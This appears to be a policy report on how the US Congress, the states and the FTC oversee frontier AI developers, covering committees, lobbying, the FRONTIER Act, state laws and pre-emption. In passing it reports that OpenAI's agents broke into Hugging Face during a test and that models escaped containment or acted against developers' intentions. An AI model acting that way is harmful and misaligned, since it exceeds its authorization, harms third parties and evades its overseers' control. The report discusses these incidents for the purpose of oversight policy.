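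Campaigning also takes up members' time. In mid-September 2026, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking them to take up AI legislation immediately, warning that Congress might not get "another warning shot" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But the House was about to break for the elections, and members left a day early after Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*).

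Congress can make routine supervision more attractive to its members by turning it into a series of events. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, would require the Commerce Department to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licenses certain sales to China. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the bill copies the law on arms sales, under which a public notice gives journalists and campaigners something to react to. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under that law, and none has stopped a sale. But officials consult committees informally before they send a notice. If a chair or senior minority member objects then, the State Department generally waits, which gives that member a result to claim credit for.

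### Divided government and the number of investigations

Party loyalty gives members of the president's party another reason to look away, because investigations can damage a president. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler estimated in 2014, using data from 1953 to 2006, that 20 extra days of investigative hearings in a month lowered the president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. That effect gives the other party a reason to hold more hearings. If members act on these motives, Congress should investigate more under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers.

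Mayhew, however, found in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that heavily publicized congressional investigations of alleged executive branch misconduct were roughly as common when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers as when it did not. Senator Joseph McCarthy, for example, investigated the Army while his fellow Republican Dwight Eisenhower was president. Mayhew counted about thirty investigations between 1946 and 1990, including only those that reached the front page of The New York Times on at least 20 days during a two-year Congress.

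Kriner and Liam Schwartz challenged this result in *Divided Government and Congressional Investigations* (2008). They measured how intensively Congress investigated in post-war hearings, as well as how often, and used statistical models to separate party control from other influences. Investigations were more frequent and more intensive under divided government, especially when the majority party was united. David Parker and Matthew Dull reached a similar conclusion in 2009 from committee investigations of alleged fraud, waste and abuse between 1947 and 2004, though they found that the effect depended on the parties and the period. Kriner and Schickler extended the data back to 1898 in *Investigating the President* (2016). They found a strong effect in the House, particularly when the parties were far apart, and a weaker one in the Senate. An average across both chambers and the whole century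 would therefore be a poor guide to what a polarized House will do now.

Linda Fowler's *Watchdogs on the Hill* (2015) studied more routine work, the hearings held by the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations committees since the 1940s. Fowler found that both public and secret hearings had become noticeably rarer since the mid-1990s, and that the committees scrutinized the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan less than they had earlier major wars. She blamed senators' declining interest in committee work, the kinds of members who joined these committees, and a wish to shield presidents, particularly Republican ones, from public inquiry.

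These results conflict less than they seem to. Mayhew counted only the biggest scandals, which either party would find hard to ignore, while the later studies included smaller investigations that a committee chair could choose not to open. Parties were also less united for much of Mayhew's period, when a conservative Southern Democrat had little reason to protect a liberal Democratic president. The decline Fowler found is in work that wins few votes under any president. Congress can therefore investigate its opponents more while doing less routine supervision, which is the kind of oversight AI developers most need.

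All these scholars studied oversight of the executive. A company doesn't belong to a party, but members of Congress may treat it as an ally or an opponent because of its dealings with a president. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. He was investigating a former Democratic president through the companies' records. President Trump has championed the AI industry, so Democrats can now embarrass him by embarrassing a developer. The same motive could lead them to neglect safety failures unconnected to the White House.

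### Many committees, none of them responsible

No committee in either chamber focuses mainly on AI. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, a law firm's survey from early 2026, describes letters, hearings and bills from across Congress. The table combines the survey's examples with two committees' responses to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face later that year.

| Committee, or its members | AI subject |
|---|---|
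| House Foreign Affairs | Licences to export chips to China |
| House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Chips that may have reached China's military |
| Senate Banking | Data centres' effect on electricity bills |
| Senate Commerce | Alleged bias in Wikipedia that could affect AI |
| Senate Judiciary | Chatbots that harm children |
| House Energy and Commerce | Chatbots that harm children |
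| Senate Health and Education | Chatbots that harm children |
| House Education and Workforce | Jobs and training |
| Senate disaster management subcommittee | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face |

This overlap makes it harder for a developer to escape attention, because one friendly chair cannot protect it from the others. Josh Hawley, for example, could open his inquiry into OpenAI from a subcommittee on disaster management. But each chair can also reasonably hope that another will do the tedious work. Three committees took up chatbots and children, a subject that parents readily understand, while nobody had a standing duty to follow how developers test unreleased models.

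Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin surveyed federal executives for *Influencing the Bureaucracy* (2014) and found that Congress had less influence relative to the White House when more committees oversaw an agency. They suggest that more committee seats may help more members win votes while weakening Congress as a whole. The usual example of this problem is the Department of Homeland Security, whose leaders appeared before 88 committees and subcommittees in 2004, according to the 9/11 Commission.

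Committees also compete for the same witness. The House Intelligence Committee had planned to take part in Huang's interview, but its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, withdrew it, according to the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes. Democratic sources said their party had no part in the decision (Solender and Curi 2026, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out of Jensen Huang*). The interview went ahead without the committee, even though Himes argued that its regular intelligence briefings made it "uniquely positioned" to ask how chips had evaded export controls (Hendrix and Jackson 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*).

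Rivalry between committees may also block a select committee on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, declined in October to rule one out. Lau and colleagues, citing Semafor, report that by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader instead of him. Schumer had not taken a position on the idea.

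House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Forming a caucus is easier because it takes nothing from anyone. Its three co-chairs come from both parties, and more than two dozen members had joined by the end of that month. They want the caucus to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions and to use members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why. A caucus is an informal group, though, and cannot issue a subpoena. It could alert a committee to an accident, but the committee's chair would still have to decide to act.

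### What the industry spends

Companies spend money on federal politics mainly by hiring lobbyists and giving to super PACs. Lobbying costs appear in quarterly reports to Congress. Super PACs, which company executives can also fund, are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. They report to the Federal Election Commission.

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on much besides AI. These sums are small for companies of this size, but $3 million can pay for several experienced lobbyists, and a subcommittee may have only one or two staff who follow AI.

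Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Federal Election Commission filings show that Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

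Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarizes a column by the journalist Casey Newton, puts spending by pro-AI super PACs and Elon Musk at nearly half a billion dollars for the election cycle. This is not an official total for the AI industry, because Musk gives money for many reasons besides AI and reports covering the last weeks of the campaign were not due until 3 December. Newton thought the donors got "almost nothing in return", and if they wanted a Congress friendly to the industry, the results support his view.

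Donors can lose an election and still have influence. Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed dozens of studies in 2003 and found little sign that donations change how legislators vote. But donations may buy access. In an experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. When offices were told that these members were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them. Such access could be particularly useful to a company that wants to keep a committee chair from starting an inquiry. Studies of votes would miss this influence, because an inquiry that never starts produces no vote.

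Democrats depend on technology donors too. Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members* reports that Jeffries received $150,000 from executives at Anduril, which makes AI weapons, and $44,300 from an executive at Palantir. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 advocacy groups asked party leaders to choose committee chairs who refuse money from industry super PACs.

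The staffer in Truthout's headline had used Anthropic's Claude to build a program that analysed House members' posts and drafted political advice. After an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning in September, one of the program's memos recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026), citing a report in The Washington Sun, says the memo also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing the researcher because Anthropic donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office said he had not known about the program or used its material, so the memo is not evidence of his own reasons, but it does put in writing a calculation that political staff usually keep to themselves.

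### The GAIN AI Act and the Republicans who resisted

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. It passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill that December.

Nvidia got what it wanted, but its contribution is hard to measure because the White House wanted the same thing. That month, the administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Republican leaders had reason to avoid a fight with their president over this, regardless of Nvidia's lobbying. But Huang had spent months lobbying Trump for the change, so Nvidia may have influenced Congress largely through the president, and that influence would not appear in its lobbying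 reports.

Republican opposition continued after the setback. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act to give Congress a say over chip exports. David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI adviser, endorsed a post calling the bill an attack on the president's authority. In the days before the committee voted, around a dozen conservative influencers published strikingly similar criticisms of the bill, and two made the same typing error. Mast accused Nvidia of paying for the campaign. Khawam notes that nobody had established who funded it and that Nvidia had not confirmed any connection. The committee passed the bill 42 to 2 on 21 January 2026.

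Lobbying seems to work best when few voters are paying attention. In late 2025 it was enough to keep the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill. By November 2026, after a scandal and an election, both Johnson and Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions to the next defence bill, and Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists.

Republicans have also defied Trump on other AI questions. Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick joined seven Democrats in asking for guardrails in September, the same week Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Hawley had opened his inquiry into OpenAI days earlier. When Nvidia reinstated Huang, four Republicans, including Mast and Crawford, publicly questioned the decision. Fitzpatrick wanted everyone with knowledge of the affair to testify, including the attorney general and the commerce secretary. Mast also released records showing that the Commerce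 Department had approved nearly 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by May.

Most of these disputes are about China, where a Republican can oppose Trump by taking the harder line that the party held until recently. A Republican who demands a developer's test logs has less political protection. Hawley demanded them anyway, which suggests that a chair's own convictions can outweigh party loyalty. But he is only one senator, and he will lose his chairmanship in January.

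### What voters want

Most Americans want the government to do more about AI. In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing "too fast". Eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. In an October survey, 66 percent of registered voters wanted more regulation.

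Polls of this kind are weak evidence of whether people will vote on the issue. An exit poll at the November elections is more useful because NBC asked voters what had mattered to them. Fifty-six percent considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, including 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. That Republican share is large enough to worry a Republican legislator in a close district.

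But the question combined AI with data centres, which voters may oppose because of noise, water use or electricity prices. On the same day, voters in at least 38 places approved bans or restrictions on data centres. A member could fully address these voters' concerns by opposing a local data centre, without ever asking how OpenAI contains its agents. Voters were also angry about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, so AI was only one of several reasons for the result.

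Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and take over on 3 January 2027, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump can still veto any bill. Overriding him takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so with full attendance Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Subpoenas do not need his signature, so investigations are the easier way for Democrats to show voters that they are acting. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* advises companies to expect investigations first.

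### What the incoming chairs have announced

House Democrats will gain powers they lacked when OpenAI gave them partial answers in August. The chair of the House Oversight Committee currently only has to consult the senior minority member before issuing a subpoena, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* explains. The new House must adopt its rules in January, but a majority is unlikely to weaken its own chairs. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas Democrats would issue.

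The likely Democratic committee chairs have mostly named targets in the administration. The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia, at Oversight, wants to investigate the Justice Department's Epstein files and the Trump family's wealth. Jamie Raskin, at Judiciary, has raised the possibility of impeaching the attorney general, and Adam Smith, at Armed Services, wants to end the war in Iran. When Garcia and Raskin asked about AI in the autumn, they wanted to know how Trump and his staff used chatbots, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

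Zoe Lofgren is another example. She announced her bid to lead the House science committee the day after the election, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026). She named AI, quantum technology and fusion as priorities for legislation. In *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, she told FedScoop about her plans for oversight, which concern Trump's cuts to research. Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has published principles for an AI safety law, which also doesn't commit her to opening an inquiry.

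House Democratic committee leaders took the clearest step towards overseeing the developers themselves when they asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. These incidents include cases where models act against their developers' intentions. The request is closer to police-patrol oversight than anything else the incoming majority has proposed, because the reporting would continue whether or not an incident reached the news. The companies can refuse for now, but from January, committee leaders who become chairs could subpoena the underlying records if a company fails to report.

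Other Democrats have written to AI companies without a chair's authority. In late October, twenty House members asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight exists, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). A month later, Greg Casar and 36 colleagues questioned Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. Delia Ramirez, who hopes to lead the Homeland Security Committee's oversight subcommittee, has asked 12 technology contractors how the department uses their products. Parents and immigrants' groups will quickly see why the last two issues matter, but the importance of a safety test is harder to convey.

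AI companies are among the subjects lawmakers have promised to examine, according to Tech Policy Press, and Democrats have said their agenda will include how developers disclose safety incidents. In their reported plans, the likely chairs have not yet specified which developer they would question, about what, or by when. After the House adopts its rules, each standing committee must send the Oversight Committee a plan for the next two years. A chair who wants to supervise frontier developers could include the 48-hour reports in that plan and assign staff to read them.

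## How findings become binding rules

A congressional committee that finds a developer acted recklessly cannot fine the developer or stop it from releasing a model. Legislators have to pass a law or persuade a regulator, a prosecutor, another official or the public to act on the findings.

| Consequence | What it requires | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature | One chamber or one hostile committee can stop it |
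| Funding conditions | A spending or defence bill that sets the condition | Developers earn most of their money elsewhere |
| Referral to prosecutors | Evidence that somebody broke an existing criminal law | The Justice Department can decline the case |
| Pressure on a regulator | An agency that already has authority over the company | The agency may listen to the president first |
| Publicity | A finding that customers, investors or voters care about | The company can wait until attention moves on |

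A committee's criminal referral is only a letter to prosecutors with evidence attached, and there may be no crime to refer. The main federal hacking law, for example, punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has shown that its staff intended the break-in. A committee could get every internal message about the breach and still have nothing a prosecutor could use.

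Funding conditions bind only developers that want government contracts. Congress could forbid agencies to buy from any developer that refuses an outside audit, but Anthropic has lost the Pentagon's business and kept growing. Only a statute can create a duty that applies to every developer.

### From the Senate's roadmap to the FRONTIER Act

The Senate began by gathering advice in late 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties held nine private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. Their report, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence. It mostly left regulation to the committees, suggesting subjects for them to consider. Critics fairly complained that its proposals for rules were vague, though its spending target was specific.

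Congress then came closer to blocking state AI laws than to passing its own. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. The vote left states free to regulate AI, but senators had not agreed on any federal rules.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which covered subjects from workforce training to cybersecurity. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have put binding duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and imposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also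 included protections for whistleblowers.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the part about frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI had disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach two days earlier. Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a press release from Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Most of the bill's ideas were already in the June draft, so the breach gave the sponsors a good argument for the bill but did not produce it. The separate bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections.

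### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier carries the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
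| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual independent audit; register; summarize the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

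The lowest tier has no revenue test, so a well-funded company with no product would still have to report accidents. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system. That official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, which is a strange choice because better methods let companies build equally capable models with less computing power.

The annual audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The verification organization has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If analysts expect a model to bring $300 billion in benefits and put the chance of a $10 trillion accident at 1 percent, the expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. The bill does not specify how to value lives, or what to do when one group gets the benefits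 and another bears the risk.

The verification organization would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, which is much more than OpenAI gave its outside reviewers in August. If it finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it. The organization then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The text does not make rejecting the advice a violation, though later regulations could require corrections in some circumstances.

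The Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power over models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could suspend such a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and for renewable periods of 90 days after a formal finding. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of such a risk.

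The bill's incident reporting rules are vaguer, because they count "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident without defining the term. The 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when a developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if its staff don't recognise it as one. OpenAI's staff failed to recognise the May events as an incident, but whether those events would have counted under the bill depends on how a regulator or judge interpreted "loss of control".

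### What the penalties would do

Most violations would carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a new violation. A company with revenue of $47 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in May, takes in about $129 million a day, so the maximum fine for one continuing violation would be about 0.8 percent of its daily revenue. If a developer stood to gain $200 million by skipping a duty, it would have to break the rule for 200 days before the maximum fines equalled the gain. Defying an emergency order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison.

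Besides the fines, a court could order a developer to comply. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue, so a friendly administration could not protect a developer just by doing nothing. These state suits raise the chance that detection leads to a penalty, which is part of the deterrence condition. But if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, the states' cases stop while that case continues. A friendly attorney general could therefore sue to pause the states' cases, then settle cheaply.

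Congress itself would learn little. From 2028, the Under Secretary would send it an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymized, aggregated data. A committee might read that developers lost control of models six times without learning which developers or models were involved. Congress would also get copies of emergency orders within three days, and yearly reports from the Government Accountability Office on whether the verification organizations are independent of the industry. A committee that wanted to examine a particular accident would still need a subpoena.

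The bill has made little progress. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The elections then changed the bargaining. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, and Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues, that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would expand incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI to help build new models. She has not released the text. Bills that have not passed by 3 January expire when this Congress ends, so she will probably have to start again with a Democratic House and a Republican president.

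### Shutdown powers and lawsuits

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, wants a narrower law passed before he joins the House leadership in January. He and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut those systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the penalties as up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order.

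Those fines are higher than the FRONTIER Act's, but the bill covers less. It applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and to incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began inside a test and mostly involved an unreleased model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) also lists proposals that would go much further than either bill by banning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

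Josh Hawley prefers to let injured people sue, and he argued for this at his September hearing. A year earlier, he and the Democrat Dick Durbin had introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court for defective design or inadequate warnings. A jury can act without waiting for an agency to write rules, and a plaintiff's lawyers can demand internal documents that a regulator never thought to request.

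Lawsuits require a victim who can prove what caused the harm, and they usually come after the harm has occurred. They also work badly for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Audits and liability can complement each other, because an audit that identified a danger is useful evidence if the developer ignored the danger. The FRONTIER Act leaves general state liability law in place but shields licensed verification organizations from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. This would encourage firms to take on the work, but a careless verifier would risk little beyond its licence.

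### The case for federal restraint

Opponents of strict rules argue that nobody yet knows which rules would help, and that a statute is hard to correct once Congress has passed it. They say laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products already apply to AI companies, so Congress can wait to see what those laws fail to cover. They also argue that slowing AI development in the United States would help China, which would not slow down. President Trump has repeatedly made the China argument, and in its legislative framework of March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

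Companies mostly object to having fifty sets of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue, which the association's economist attributed to faster adoption of AI. The figure depends on the association's own assumptions, so it is weak evidence of how much would be saved. Matt Schruers, who heads the association, makes the better argument that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

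This is a serious objection to some AI laws, but not to those about frontier developers, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford lawyers in three states. The argument about uncertainty is harder to answer. If evaluators cannot yet measure catastrophic risk reliably, a law that requires them to certify it may produce confident reports based on little evidence. That is a reason to begin with disclosure and incident reports, as the states did, because these do not depend on a mature science of testing.

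### What the states require

| Measure | What developers must do | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Protects whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator |
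| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Similar transparency duties | Adds independent third-party audits |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Nothing compulsory | Offers legal protection to developers that a licensed private body certifies |

The California and New York laws place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's law took effect in January 2026, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

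SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have had California license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. A certified developer would have had a defence if someone sued it over harm its model caused. This would have given developers a reason to seek certification voluntarily, but it could also have led them to choose the most lenient certifier and then use the certificate against victims in court. The FRONTIER Act also relies on licensed private bodies, but it requires the largest developers to use them and gives those developers no such defence.

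California shows how findings can become law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their report of June 2025 recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53, a less strict bill than SB 1047, along those lines, and Newsom signed it that September. The report was not binding, but it mattered because a legislator had a bill ready and the governor who had asked for the advice also had to decide whether to sign.

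Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, says states acted because Congress had not. Passing laws was also easier in California, New York and Illinois, because Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers in each state, and none of those legislatures has the US Senate's practice of requiring 60 votes for most bills. California has the added advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. States also copy one another. IAPP's *A view from DC* explains that Illinois added audits to a model California and New York had already tried, and that the federal draft then expanded the audits.

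Republican states have found it harder. Fiefia's own bill would have required safety plans and incident reports from developers above the same 10²⁶ threshold. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with almost 70 percent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

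### Where pre-emption stands

No federal statute now pre-empts, or overrides, state laws on frontier developers, but the administration has tried to limit state AI laws in other ways. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

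The threats may still have influenced Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. But the state's politicians had already delayed the original law, so they might have weakened it without federal pressure.

Congress has the clearest power to pre-empt state laws, and the dispute there is about wording. After the June draft appeared, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that it turned a floor under state laws into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Sources also disagreed about whether the draft would override existing state laws. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not, but DLA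 Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) said it could override all three frontier laws.

The FRONTIER Act as introduced is narrower. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that the clause could override older state laws despite the word "new."

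The clause also has no delayed start, so states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first audit. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework requirement before a federal one replaced it.

Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws stand and override only weaker ones. This answers Carson's complaint but gives courts the difficult job of deciding which laws are stronger. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but it is much less obvious whether a public annual audit protects people better than a continuous confidential review. Companies would also still face some of the differences between state laws that they want Congress to remove, so the industry has less reason to support this version.

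### Influence through a regulator

Legislators can also act through an agency that already has power over companies. The best-known study of whether this works concerns the FTC, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In the 1970s the commission pursued whole industries and proposed limits on television advertising to children. Congress then turned against it, cut back its powers in 1980 and briefly let its funding lapse. Many observers concluded that the commission had been out of control until Congress noticed.

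Barry Weingast and Mark Moran disagreed in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), arguing that the commission had been doing what its overseers in the Senate wanted. Between 1976 and 1979, many of the senators who favoured an active commission left the relevant subcommittee, and their successors opposed it. Weingast and Moran tested this on the commission's cases from 1964 to 1976, using a campaign group's ratings to measure how liberal the subcommittee's members were. The mix of cases shifted with those ratings. The senators rarely had to intervene, because the commission knew they influenced its budget and appointments.

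Terry Moe criticized this account in *An Assessment of the Positive Theory of "Congressional Dominance"* (1987) for concentrating on Congress and neglecting presidents, courts and the agency's own staff, all of whom influence what an agency does. A correlation cannot show whether senators influenced commissioners or the reverse. President Nixon's appointees had reorganized the commission after Ralph Nader's researchers and the American Bar Association criticized it in 1969, and the public's growing interest in consumer protection could have influenced both senators and commissioners.

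Moe's objection has become stronger. In 2026 the Supreme Court ruled, in a case about Trump's removal of FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, that presidents can now dismiss officials like her without cause. The incoming Democratic majorities can question the commission and cut its budget, but Trump can dismiss its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who also sits on the White House's AI task force. Ferguson is therefore likely to worry more about the president than about a hostile subcommittee.

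### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory orders for information that most news reports called subpoenas. Each was more than 50 pages long. The commission asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and planned to take testimony from senior executives, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* and The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, both relaying Axios. It also intended to send demands to other organizations later.

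These powers belong to the commission, not Congress. CBS News reported that the commission could make the companies testify before Congress, but this appears to be a mistake, since its demands require testimony to the commission. According to Axios, the inquiry was under way before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, so the senators' September letters did not start it.

The commission's power comes from a law that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer advertised its models as carefully contained while its staff knew the models were escaping, the commission could call that deceptive. It has also sued companies that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. It is less clear how the law applies to an unreleased model that breaks into another company's servers, because the developer sold nothing to the victim. Ferguson has suggested that developers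 should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test end up hacking someone, though his opinion as chairman does not change what the law covers.

Another limit is that the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act. Instead, it obtains an order, often by agreement, and can seek fines if the company breaks it. An order can last for many years, so it would work as binding rules for one developer, but it would not apply to that developer's competitors.

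The inquiry could still help Congress. The law that keeps the commission's files confidential does not let the commission withhold them from congressional committees. A committee chair who wants the records that OpenAI did not give Greg Casar could therefore ask the commission for whatever it has collected. The companies could anticipate such a request and may argue harder over what they give the commission.

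### The White House Accord

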